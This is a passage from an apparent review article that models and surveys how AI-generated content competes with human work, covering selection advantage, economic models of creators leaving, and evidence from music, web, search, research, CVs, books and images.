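| Very many | *m* = 0.16 | *m* = 0.53 |

When people choose between pairs of descriptions, there is no longer a range in which both kinds of text persist. A person who is shown two AI descriptions can't choose a human one, so people who prefer human text can no longer sustain it once it becomes rare. AI text takes over completely above a threshold of about a third and dies out below it. Whether human work keeps a niche therefore depends partly on how widely people can search for it.

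### When the preference changes with the mix

The model's *w* is constant, but in the search simulation of Yu and colleagues, the AI ranker's odds ratio varied with the pool share, between 1.6 and 3.2. AI text would take 6.3 rounds to go from 5% to 50% with *w* set to 1.6, and 2.5 rounds with *w* set to 3.2.

A selector's taste may also move toward whatever it encounters, as users' tastes do in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. This can push *w* across 1. Suppose that selectors favour AI text two to one when it fills more than half the pool, and human text two to one otherwise. AI text then dies out if it starts at 40% of the pool and takes over if it starts at 60%. A brief flood of cheap AI items could therefore carry the pool past the halfway point and have a lasting effect, even if production costs later became equal. Larger choice sets speed up the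 takeover, as they do when tastes are fixed.

Selectors also disagree with one another. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random variation in taste to the retraining loop and proves that the loop still converges. Random disagreement about individual items averages out, so it doesn't preserve variety the way a lasting disagreement between people and AI selectors does.

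They also prove that without outside data, a small change in what selectors reward can produce a very different end state. In the recursion, for example, AI text eventually takes over if *w* is 1.01 and disappears if it is 0.99. Experiments can't measure *w* precisely enough to predict which kind of text will take over when *w* is this close to 1. They can still show that any change would be slow, since at a *w* of 1.01, AI text takes about 300 rounds to go from 5% to 50%.

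A steady supply of human work makes the outcome less extreme. Suppose a fraction *α* of each round's new items comes from people who write by hand whatever selectors choose. The AI share then settles at

[(1 − *α*)*w* − 1]/(*w* − 1),

or at zero if this is negative. If *α* is a fifth, AI text with a *w* of 3.35 levels off at 71%. With a *w* of 1.1 it can't spread at all, because the extra selections don't make up for the fifth of the pool that human writers refill each round. Zhao and colleagues prove a related result for models that retrain on a mixture of selected output and reference data. Their guarantee of a single stable outcome requires a reference share above 1 − 1/*K*, which is half of the data if raters compare pairs and 90% if they compare ten items. Smaller shares may also be enough, but the proof doesn't cover them.

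### How producers copy

The recursion assumes that producers copy each type in proportion to its success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a behaviour, identified by Schlag, that leads to the replicator dynamics. Each producer looks at another chosen at random and, if that producer earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. Producers don't need to know the selector's preferences or even the average earnings of AI users.

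Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof for a large population in which producers compare only their latest results. Luck then affects who copies whom, so an AI user who has a bad week may copy a successful human writer. But because the probability of copying rises linearly with the gap between the two producers' results, these chance effects cancel out and only the difference in average earnings matters. The result fails if the probability depends on the gap in any other way.

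The straight line matters because gains from AI writing can be rare and large, as they were in the simulated shop. Suppose human writers always earn $10, while AI users earn $9 four times out of five and $20 the fifth time, for an average of $11.20. With proportional copying, AI use spreads. If producers instead copy anyone who earned more, however small the margin, AI use declines because four out of five comparisons favour the human writer.

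Producers may also respond faster than imitation allows. Under the replicator dynamics, a method that nobody uses can never appear, and one that few people use spreads slowly at first. Real producers can read that AI helps and try it without seeing a neighbour succeed. If a tenth of the remaining human writers switched each round because AI had any advantage at all, AI text would go from 5% to 50% in about six rounds, whether the strength of the preference, *w*, was 1.1 or 3.35. The Encyclopedia also warns that imitation can mislead, because a method that succeeds in the current mix may lose its advantage once many people adopt it.

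### Crowding and penalties for common styles

The model tracks shares and ignores the size of the market, but selectors have limited places and buyers have limited money. In the market that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average selling book earned less than half as much as before. Producers who respond to income would eventually stop adding books, and *k* would fall. Whether AI users or human writers stop first depends on their costs, which economic models of effort and exit include.

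Extra items also help a producer less when they compete mainly with each other. If a selector accepts at most one item from each producer, a producer who submits twenty benefits only because the selector can pick the best of them. This rule directly limits the effect of *k* without changing *w*, so it would suit the second and third markets in the table above but not the first.

Selectors might also come to penalise AI text as it becomes common. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females is the classic example of an advantage that shrinks with success. Members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average, so the ratio returns to even. The advantage of AI text could shrink in a similar way if recruiters grew tired of identical cover letters, or if an AI selector learned to recognise the style and mark it down. When Haverals and Martin truthfully labelled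 GPT-4's literary passages as AI-written, the AI models' *w* for them was only 0.42.

Suppose that *w* falls in a straight line from 3.35 when AI text is very rare to 0.5 when it fills the pool. The AI share stops growing at about 82%, where *w* reaches 1, so the penalty keeps human text in the market, but only as a minority. If AI items also multiply twice as fast (*k* = 2), the AI share stops growing only when *w* has fallen to 0.5, which in this example means no human text is left.

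## Economic models of whether human producers stay

The recursion in the last section leaves out producers' costs, so it can't show whether a writer who loses half her readers keeps writing, writes less or stops. Economic models that include these costs differ on who leaves and why.

### A contest for attention

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, build on the Tullock contest, a standard model in which each player's share of a prize equals their share of everyone's effort. On a single topic, creator *i* produces an amount *x*ᵢ, adjusted for quality, and all human creators together produce *s*. AI trained on their work produces *αs*^*β*, where *α* measures how efficiently it uses the data and *β*, between 0 and 1, how fast its output grows with more data. Total attention is *μs*^*γ*, so audiences also grow as people create more. The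 creator's payoff is

*u*ᵢ = *μs*^*γ* × *x*ᵢ/(*s* + *αs*^*β*) − *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

The fraction is her share of attention, and the last term is her cost.

The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of outputs at which no creator could gain by changing only their own. The AI isn't a player, because its output is determined by what people make. Yao and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists if costs rise at least in proportion to output and *β* is at least as large as *γ*, meaning that AI output responds to extra human work at least as strongly as attention does. The equilibrium is a reasonable forecast because creators will reach it if they keep adjusting their output in the direction that raises their payoff.

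The selector here is neutral, since a unit of AI content draws as much attention as a unit of human content. Suppose instead that it counts each AI unit *b* times, so that *b* plays the part of the selection advantage *w*. The creator's share becomes

*x*ᵢ/(*s* + *bαs*^*β*),

which is the share she would have under a neutral selector if the AI were *b* times as efficient. A biased selector therefore needs no new theory. Anything the model predicts for creators when AI becomes three times as efficient, it also predicts when selectors come to favour AI content three to one.

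In a simple example, ten identical creators compete for attention worth a fixed $100, and each unit of work costs $1. Without AI, they make 90 units in total and each earn a profit of $1. If AI then produces as much as all of them together (*α* = 1, *β* = 1), they make 45 units and their profit falls to 50 cents each. If selectors also favour AI content with a *b* of 3.35, the advantage used in the last section, they make about 21 units and earn 23 cents each.

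No creator in the model leaves, however weak the competition makes them, because it assumes no fixed costs such as rent and a creator's first small piece of work always earns more than it costs. That assumption should temper the paper's most hopeful result. Yao and colleagues prove that, in a large market, AI can reduce total human output only by a limited factor, and they describe the outcome as closer to symbiosis than to conflict. But the possible reduction grows with *α*. In the example, human output falls by a factor of 1 + *α*, so if AI produced ten times as much as people, one eleventh of the human work would remain.

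### When creators can switch to AI

In a second version, any creator can stop working by hand and post AI content at no cost. If *m* of them do, the AI content on the topic is *m* times *αs*^*β*.

An equilibrium need not exist when there are several topics. Yao and colleagues construct a case with two creators. When one switches to AI, the other faces more competition and produces less. The AI then has less to learn from and gets worse, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. The second then has a reason to try AI, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

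On a single topic, an equilibrium exists if *β* + *γ* is at least 1. In that equilibrium, the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient keep working by hand. The proportion who use AI rises as AI improves, and approaches 100% if the number of creators grows much faster than the attention available to them.

The table extends the example with ten creators. Each AI user now produces 5% as much as all the human creators combined. All the creators start out working by hand, then switch to AI one at a time, as long as switching makes the next creator better off.

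| | No AI | AI, neutral selector | AI, *b* = 3.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators still working by hand | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Human output (units) | 90 | 58 | 21 |
| AI output (units) | 0 | 17 | 9 |
| Human exposure share | 100% | 77% | 43% |
| Profit per human creator | $1.00 | $4.81 | $10.68 |
| Profit per AI user | – | $3.85 | $7.16 |

The creators who remain do better than before, as in some of Yao and colleagues' simulations when AI became powerful. The $100 is fixed whatever people produce, and fewer of them now spend money competing for it. Audiences do worse, getting 75 units of content instead of 90, and only 30 when the selector favours AI. The selector's preference even reduces AI content, from 17 units to 9, because it drives out the human work that the AI learns from.

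Yao and colleagues find that when people can choose which topics to write about, stronger AI pushes them from popular topics toward niche ones. AI learns most where people have written most, so popular topics lose their appeal to writers first. This is a more optimistic picture of displacement, but it assumes that AI learns nothing about one topic from writing about another.

### Work that keeps its value and work that dates

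Whether human creators can keep competing with an AI also depends on how long their work stays useful to it. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models a contest over many rounds between one AI and one human creator, who represents all human creators. In each round, both post an item and a user picks one. The human item is always somewhat better, but the gap narrows as the AI accumulates human work on the topic.

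On topics such as history or basic mathematics, old work never loses its value, so the gap keeps closing and the human creator eventually stops. This result depends on the assumed costs. When the two items are almost equally good, the user picks the human one about half the time, so the creator leaves only if an item costs more than half of what a guaranteed reader is worth. The costs in the simulations were all slightly above that, at 52% to 56%. Creators with costs below half could stay indefinitely, but a selector that favours AI content would shrink this group. With an advantage of 3.35 for AI content, the human item would be picked only 23% of the time when the two are equally good, and creators with costs between 23% and 50% would have to leave too.

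News and fashion go out of date quickly. If an item loses half its value to the AI each round, even a creator who posts every round never gives the AI more than the equivalent of one full item to learn from (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on). The AI therefore never closes the gap with the human creator, who can stay in the market for as long as the market lasts.

Creators who stay may still not earn a living, though. In Esmaeili and colleagues' strategy for these topics, a creator alternates equal periods of working and pausing, so that the AI's material goes stale. They also construct a case in which a creator who posts in more than a tenth of the rounds loses money overall. AI that retrieves today's articles when it answers a question further weakens the protection creators get from staleness, since it doesn't have to wait to learn from those articles. Esmaeili and colleagues suggest modeling such systems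 as if content went out of date more slowly.

### When nobody checks how the work was made

In the contest model, higher-quality work gets more attention, whoever produced it. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) considers evaluators, such as journal editors, employers or platforms, who can't judge quality without spending resources to inspect the work. Some of the work draws on years of human learning, and some relies mainly on AI. Producers of either kind may use AI tools, so the two kinds differ in the learning behind the work, not in who typed it.

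Let *q*_H be the value of the work with human learning behind it and *q*_L the value of the AI work. Evaluators inspect an item only if

*g* × (*q*_H − *q*_L) ≥ *c*_v,

where *g*, between 0 and 1, is how reliably inspection tells the two apart and *c*_v is what it costs. If human work is worth $10, AI work is worth $4 and *g* is one half, inspection is worth up to $3 an item. An editor whose time costs more than that will stop checking.

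Without checks, every item earns the average value of the pool. If human work has pool share *λ*, that reward is

*λq*_H + (1 − *λ*)*q*_L = 4 + 6*λ* dollars.

Suppose human work costs $6 to produce. Human producers break even when *λ* is one third and leave if it falls lower. They leave even though their work is worth $4 more than it costs, because part of that value raises the reward for other producers' work. Once they have left, none has a reason to return, since a lone human producer would earn about $4 for work that costs $6. Cao calls this value collapse. It is a version of George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car pay an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

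When human producers' costs vary, some producers leaving can cause others to leave. Suppose the pool starts out half human, the amount of AI work stays fixed, and human producers' costs are spread evenly from $5 to $9. The reward is $7, so half of them leave. That cuts the human share to a third and the reward to $6, so more leave. The human share then falls to 20%, then 5%, then zero. If costs instead run from $4 to $8, producers stop leaving when half remain, because the reward is then $6, which covers the costs of those still in the pool. Whether all human producers leave thus depends on how low the lowest costs among them are.

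This argument holds even if nobody prefers AI text, but such a preference would drive human producers out sooner. If evaluators paid $1 less than the average for human work, human producers would leave once their share fell below one half instead of one third.

The argument holds only if human work is better. If human and AI work were equally valuable, checking would be pointless and nothing of value would be lost when the more expensive kind disappeared. Cao accepts that displacement may then be efficient for things people only consume, but argues that research and other knowledge are different because later work and models build on them. An evaluator who skips a check doesn't bear the resulting harm to later work and models.

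Cao also argues that better AI speeds up the collapse, but the model only partly supports this. If AI work rises in value from $4 to $5, the most that inspection can be worth falls from $3 to $2.50, so evaluators stop checking sooner. But the average reward also rises, and human producers now stay until their share falls below a fifth. Better AI helps them in an unchecked market because every item in the model sells at the average value, however many items there are. In a crowded market like that for self-published novels, a large supply of decent AI work could drive people out even if it raised the average quality.

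### The curse of precision

Human producers might stay in business but stop supplying what AI needs. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model an AI firm that buys work from creators to train its model. They treat each piece of work as an estimate of the best answer to a user's question, with two kinds of error. One is specific to the creator, who can reduce it with effort. The other is shared by many creators, such as a fashion, a prejudice or a habit picked up from the same AI tool. Averaging many pieces removes the individual errors but leaves the shared one.

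Even when the firm must pay for what it uses, it pays creators too little to elicit the ideal amount of effort. Suppose an original creator, who shares none of the common error, adds $1 of value with every unit of effort, and *h* units cost her *h*²/2 dollars. The ideal is one unit, where the cost of a little more effort equals the value it adds. But to get *h* units, the firm must offer *h* dollars for each, so its profit is *h* − *h*², which is highest at half a unit, or half the ideal. In a large market of equally conventional creators, effort falls only to 79% of the ideal. Their work is so repetitive that the ideal effort for each is already low, and the firm gains less by paying them less. Dai and colleagues call the difference an originality penalty. It means that original creators' effort falls further short of the ideal, not that the firm pays them a lower price.

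The "curse of precision" develops over time. As the AI model becomes more precise, conventional creators rely on it more and the error they share grows, which makes their work less useful for training. The firm can't tell the two types of creator apart when it buys, so it offers a single price. Once conventional work is almost worthless for training, that price, in dollars per unit of effort, can't profitably exceed the fraction of creators who are original. If nine in ten are conventional, the cap is 10 cents, though a unit of original effort may be worth as much as $1. Raising the price does little good because, by assumption, it attracts conventional creators faster than original ones.

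If the original creators leave, no quantity of conventional work can make up for them. With the other quantities set to 1, the model's precision *K* approaches the solution of

*K* = 1/(1 + *λK*),

where *λ* now measures how strongly a better model increases the common error. With no such feedback, the ceiling is 1. With a *λ* of 2, it is one half. Training data also goes out of date, so a model that once exceeded the ceiling thanks to original work would sink back to it. Unlike in model collapse, the firm keeps buying new human work, and the trouble is that the work has become too uniform.

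The proofs show that the price has a cap and that precision has a ceiling if original creators leave, but not that they will leave. Whether the cap drives them out depends on what they could earn elsewhere, and the model leaves out income from readers, which many writers live on. Dai and colleagues also assume an AI firm that cares only about immediate profit, and they acknowledge that original creators would not be driven out if the firm could pay each type separately. Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to their contribution. This restores efficiency in the model because the intermediary knows who is original. The firm lacks that information, which is why it has to offer a single price.

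### Paying for training data

AI firms that depend on human work might pay for it to keep people producing. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) find that these payments can cause creators to lose customers and still leave them better off.

One model resembles a stock-photo site. Two creators, one better than the other, sell their work through a platform, which also offers an AI trained on the work of both. Customers have different tastes and can either buy whichever creator's work suits them or have the AI make exactly what they want. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for the AI's. A creator who doesn't cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her.

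The table applies Luo and colleagues' formulas to the example values in their paper, scaled to 1,000 customers and to dollars. Creators get 30% of the revenue from their own sales. Where the platform pays for data, they also split 30% of the AI's revenue equally.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
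| Price of AI work | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI's customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's profit | $52 | $0 | $712 |
| Stronger creator's profit | $260 | $277 | $814 |

If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to leave the weaker creator enough sales to cover her costs, or it loses her data and its AI gets worse. It therefore keeps the price of the creators' work low. Once she earns a share of the AI's revenue, she will stay even without any sales. The platform can then raise the price of the creators' work and steer customers to the AI, which brings in more money. The AI and its price are the same in both cases.

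Here the weaker creator loses all her customers, but her income rises and she keeps supplying work, so she is displaced in some senses but not others. Customers' total benefit (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay) drops from about $620 to $28. The platform's profit falls by about $400, so in this example it would pay for data only if the law required it. Luo and colleagues prove that the total gain to everyone still rises, because more customers get work that fits their taste exactly.

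If the platform doesn't pay creators for their data, their sales hold steady as AI improves, because the platform still needs to keep the creators. If it does pay, each improvement shifts more of the stronger creator's customers to AI, until AI serves everyone and both creators earn money only from their data.

The weaker creator's sales are safe without payment only because she supplies half the training data, so her departure would hurt the platform. On a site with a million photographers, losing one would barely affect the platform, so it would have little reason to protect that person's sales. The threat to leave also fails if the platform can keep using what it has already copied. The model therefore probably overstates how well unpaid creators would keep their customers. If creators are paid, an equal split of the money supports even one whose data barely helps, but Luo and colleagues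 find that a split based on contributions to AI quality may not.

A different payment has the opposite effect on human work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform that pays a bonus for any item whose earnings pass a threshold. Creators can make what they like best at some cost or take a random item from an AI for free. The AI oversupplies some styles and undersupplies others, and items in the undersupplied styles earn more because they face less competition. The bonus therefore goes mostly to items in those styles, which encourages people to make them without AI, and the platform doesn't need to detect AI content. AI items that happen to be in those styles also earn the bonus, and some AI use always remains.

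The two results are compatible because a share of the AI's revenue pays creators whether or not anyone buys their own work, while the bonus pays only for work that has found an audience. Chaimanowong's scheme depends on AI users not being able to target gaps in the market easily. If an AI agent could read the sales figures and make whatever was scarce, the bonus would attract AI content too.

### Where the models disagree

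| Model | What drives people out | Does AI depend on human work? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Free AI pays better than costly work by hand | Yes, its output grows with theirs | The most efficient stay and may earn more |
| Esmaeili and colleagues | AI catches up in quality | Yes, and old work may lose its value | People leave lasting topics but can stay in those that date |
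| Cao | Rewards track the average of the pool | Not in the market itself, though later models suffer | Costly human work can disappear even though it is better |
| Dai and colleagues | One low price for original and conventional work | Yes, especially on original work | Original creators may leave, and AI then stops improving |
| Luo and colleagues | The platform steers customers to AI | Yes, and creators can withdraw their data | With payment, creators lose sales but gain income |
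| Chaimanowong | Free AI pays better than costly work by hand | Not modelled | A bonus for high earners brings back some human work |

Yao and colleagues and Cao both predict that the producers with the highest costs leave first. In Yao's contest model, output is already adjusted for quality, so a high cost marks someone who is inefficient, and little is lost when that person turns to AI. In Cao's market, a high cost reflects years of learning that make the work more valuable. The models differ on whether selectors can recognise good work. Competition from AI removes weak producers if selectors can, but may remove the best if they can't. To tell which model fits a market, one would need to know how good the departing producers' work was as well as how many left.

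In most of these models, AI's need for human work doesn't protect the people who produce it. In the contest model, if *β* is one half and human output falls to a quarter of its earlier level, AI output falls only to a half, so AI's share of the total rises. In Dai and colleagues' model, the AI firm loses its best suppliers because it doesn't look ahead. The need gives creators power only in Luo and colleagues' model, where they can take their data away and the platform knows how much it would lose if they did.

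## What has happened in real markets

The economic models disagree about whether human producers leave, so this section looks at markets that already have AI content. The relevant facts about each market are how much AI content producers supply, how much of it gets selected, who or what selects it, and whether people now produce less. Few markets have data on all four.

### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, has used its own detector to find AI music since early 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, for instance because software had played them to collect royalties. If that proportion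 still holds, AI music accounts for roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of genuine listening.

Comparing AI music's half of uploads with its 3% of streams exaggerates how much listeners avoid it. Uploads are new, but streams cover the whole catalogue, including songs that were famous before AI music generators existed. A fairer measure would be the AI share of streams among tracks uploaded in the same month, which the announcement doesn't include.

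Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. Listeners can still find these tracks by searching, though a new setting will let them hide AI music there too. Because Deezer stops its selector from choosing AI tracks, their low share of streams doesn't show what the selector would have chosen otherwise.

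*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But AI-made songs need not be common for most listeners to have at least one. If only one in 500 saved songs were AI-made, a listener with 420 saved songs would still have a 57% chance of having one or more.

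The number of AI tracks uploaded to Deezer kept growing even though Deezer left them out of its recommendations and few people played them. This fits poorly with the idea that producers copy what selectors reward. Deezer believes that most uploaders are after royalties from fake plays. In July, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the company would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months. Some uploaders may still be responding to selectors, since musicians usually release the same track on many services and other services may recommend it.

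None of these figures shows whether musicians release less than before. The October announcement cites a study for the music industry that estimates that nearly a quarter of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028, but this is a forecast, and Deezer took part in the study.

### Web pages

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written differ by a factor of two, partly because some studies count all existing pages and others only new ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimates that about 24% contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only new English-language articles. The AI-written share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two,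 then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to March 2026.

Both estimates rely on detectors, which sometimes flag human text and sometimes miss AI text. If a detector flags a fraction *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a fraction *a* of the human ones and misses a fraction *b* of the AI ones, the true AI share is

(*f* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

Graphite, a marketing company, tested three commercial AI detectors on 6,000 articles it had generated with AI and on articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. The detectors missed 0.1% to 2.0% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the older ones. Errors that small hardly change an estimate that 50% of articles are AI-generated. However, the test didn't include AI drafts edited by people, which are probably harder to detect.

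Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimates for detector errors, letting the error rates vary with the language, length and type of page. Detectors can fail outside the conditions they were built for. One detector they used on English pages caught only 15% of AI text in a multilingual test, so they didn't use it on other languages.

The two studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite finds a plateau, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. If half of new pages were AI-written, the AI share of all pages would keep rising from 24%, but more slowly as it approached 50%, so the acceleration must have another cause. People may be replacing pages faster or using AI to edit old ones, or AI may be spreading in the shop and business pages that Graphite's sample of articles leaves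 out.

AI text is most common on the least prominent sites, where fewest people are likely to see it. It appears on 27.5% of pages on these sites, which include those of small local businesses, but on 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most prominent sites. Government and university sites have the least, at about 6%. The study measures prominence by PageRank, which can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site. Based on the study's average PageRank figures, that person would see AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of pages, compared with its 24% share of the pool. The difference doesn't necessarily reflect a dislike of AI text, because many prominent sites earned their links before AI could write.

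### Search results and chatbot citations

Google's results contain much less AI writing than the supply of new articles would suggest. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. An AI detector flagged 14% of the articles and 7% of those in first place as AI-written. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, and correcting for its errors lowers the figures to about 10% and 3%. Graphite suggests that AI's share of new articles stopped growing because publishers noticed how badly AI articles ranked.

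Google ranks old pages as well as new ones, so the selection advantage *w* of AI articles depends on which pages are counted in the pool. If AI articles make up half of the pool and 14% of the results, *w* is only 0.16, a severe penalty. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 20% of English-language pages contained AI text in June 2025. Measured against that pool, *w* is about 0.65, or 0.46 after correcting for detector errors. The comparison is rough because the two studies define AI text differently, but it suggests that much of the apparent penalty arises because new articles compete with old ones, many of which have had years to gather links.

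Chatbots cite AI text more often, though the rate depends on the question. The same Graphite study found that AI had written 18% of the articles that ChatGPT cited and 18% of those that Perplexity cited. *RAG Collapse*, written later by two of Graphite's researchers, gives separate figures for questions that compare products or places and questions that ask for advice. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

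| Study | Questions | When asked | AI share of cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Popular search topics | June 2025 | 18% |
| *RAG Collapse* | Comparisons | January 2026 | 41.1% |
| *RAG Collapse* | Comparisons | June 2026 | 45.8% |
| *RAG Collapse* | Advice | January 2026 | 20.6% |
| *RAG Collapse* | Advice | June 2026 | 27.5% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health, environment | Published in 2026 | 16% |

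The studies in the table used different questions and detectors, so their results don't show a rise from 18% to 46% in a year. *RAG Collapse* provides the best evidence of growth because it used the same questions twice. Over about five months, the AI share rose by 4.7 percentage points for comparisons and 6.9 for advice.

Marketers most want to influence answers to comparison questions, such as "What are the best kettles?", because those answers can name their products. The high share of AI articles cited for these questions suggests that publishers use AI to write articles for chatbots to find, as the adaptation loop predicts. But it doesn't show that chatbots prefer AI articles, since a chatbot with no preference would also cite many of them on topics where they are very common.

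The sources available to chatbots also differ from those available to readers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation. When publishers of human-written news block crawlers, AI text may make up a larger share of the pages chatbots can still access, and even a chatbot with no preference for AI text will then cite more of it.

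Human writers can also lose income even when an AI system chooses their work. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery studied the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Nearly 30% of the sites cited in the summaries didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results, so the summaries add a separate round of selection. The cited sites were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results. Well over half of the cited pages carried display advertising, which earns nothing when a reader stops at the summary.

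AI text is less common where editors choose what to publish. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. A detector classified about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers. These papers may have fewer people to write articles and fewer to reject AI copy, so their higher rates could come from either supply or selection.

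### Research papers

In research, people still make most decisions about what to publish, but papers have become much easier to produce. Cao cites an estimate that content modified by LLMs makes up 22.5% of computer science abstracts, up from 2.4% before ChatGPT. Since few researchers used LLMs before then, most of the 2.4% is probably error in the method, which would put the true share nearer 20%.

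The clearest surge is in papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey with free data. A simple paper of this kind tests whether one factor, such as a nutrient in the diet, is associated with one disease. Researchers had published these papers at a steady rate for nearly a decade, but the rate rose about 47-fold around the time LLMs became widely available. The number of papers repeating a pairing that others had already tested also rose 17-fold between 2022 and 2024.

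The timing suggests that LLMs contributed to the surge in formulaic papers, but it doesn't show that they wrote the papers or that reviewers preferred AI prose. Measuring that preference would require comparing acceptance rates for AI-written and human-written submissions of similar quality. The surge does show that producers can turn out much more formulaic work once writing it takes little effort, even if selectors' standards don't change.

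The volume of submissions also weakens peer review. An examination of 300 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference found fabricated citations in at least 50, although three to five reviewers had read each one. This resembles the unchecked market in Cao's model. These figures don't show that researchers write fewer papers of their own. But the volume strains reviewers' time, and researchers who do careful work may wait longer and get worse reviews.

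AI-generated security reports have put honest researchers' rewards at risk even though no selector preferred those reports. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws. In 2025, about 20% of submissions were AI-generated, while the share of all reports that were valid fell to about 5%. The maintainer considered ending the payments, including those to honest researchers.

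### Job applications

There are no comparable counts for hiring, and the evidence is mostly press reports. Employers and applicants describe pressures in both directions. *A CV used to be a candidate's account of themselves* (Cawley, November 2026) reported that most recruiters doubt that candidates write their own CVs. In the two reports from the same month mentioned in the opening section, some applicants rewrote their CVs to get past AI screening and others did so to avoid sounding like AI.

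Recruiters have reasons to mark down an obviously AI-written CV. *Even professional CV writers are warning not to use AI* (Hale, 2026) lists flawless text, exaggerated skills and inaccurate information as giveaways. The last two concern honesty rather than style, so a recruiter who penalises them isn't necessarily biased against AI. The warning comes from CV writers, who compete with AI for business, but it is consistent with the CV simulations in which AI rewrites added many unsupported claims.

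The belief that AI screeners prefer AI-written CVs is also spreading. In October 2026, The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* said the signs are that it does. Clark (2026), in *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?*, called the possibility a new danger in a hiring "arms race". Applicants who believe such reports have a reason to use AI whether or not the software screening them has the preference, so even a mistaken belief can increase the supply of AI-written CVs.

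The two pressures can also cancel out. If software doubles the odds that an AI-written CV reaches the shortlist and a suspicious recruiter then halves its odds of an interview, the applicant gains nothing from the AI style. The best strategy is to use AI in a way that scores well with the software but that a recruiter wouldn't notice. If many applicants manage this, detectors will undercount AI-written CVs, and recruiters will penalise mainly those who use AI clumsily.

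None of these reports gives the AI-written share of applications, shortlists or hires. They show that applicants adapt, but not whether adapting works or how much applicants who write without AI have lost.

### Books

The data on whether human output fell are better for books. The number of new e-books appearing on Amazon each month rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The study it summarizes, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), found that books containing AI text made up more than half of the releases in 2025. Readers used these books less than others, judging by sales ranks and the number of ratings.

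Most of that gap came from differences between authors. People who publish AI books seem to be those whose books would attract fewer readers anyway, so the gap is not a clean measure of how readers respond to AI prose. Another version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), found that the gap shrank over time. It put readers' gain from the extra choice at a modest 7% in 2025.

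After LLMs arrived, authors who had already been publishing released more books, and their output of books without AI text stayed stable. The market totals are consistent with this. Even if 60% of releases in late 2025 contained AI text, the other 40% would be 120,000 books a month, as many as all releases three years earlier. Human work's share of new releases could therefore fall by more than half without any drop in output.

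Output can stay stable while income falls, as average earnings from self-published novels showed. Established authors may keep writing for a while because they enjoy it, have readers waiting or hope that sales will recover. Their record also leaves out people who would have started writing by hand but used AI instead, and people who never started because the market looked too crowded.

### Images

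Studies of image markets find that people produced fewer images. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online marketplace that began to allow AI images if sellers labelled them. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected part of a market with the change over the same period in a less affected part. Human-made images lost ground to AI images, and sellers produced fewer human-made images. Buyers benefited because the quality and variety of the images on sale improved.

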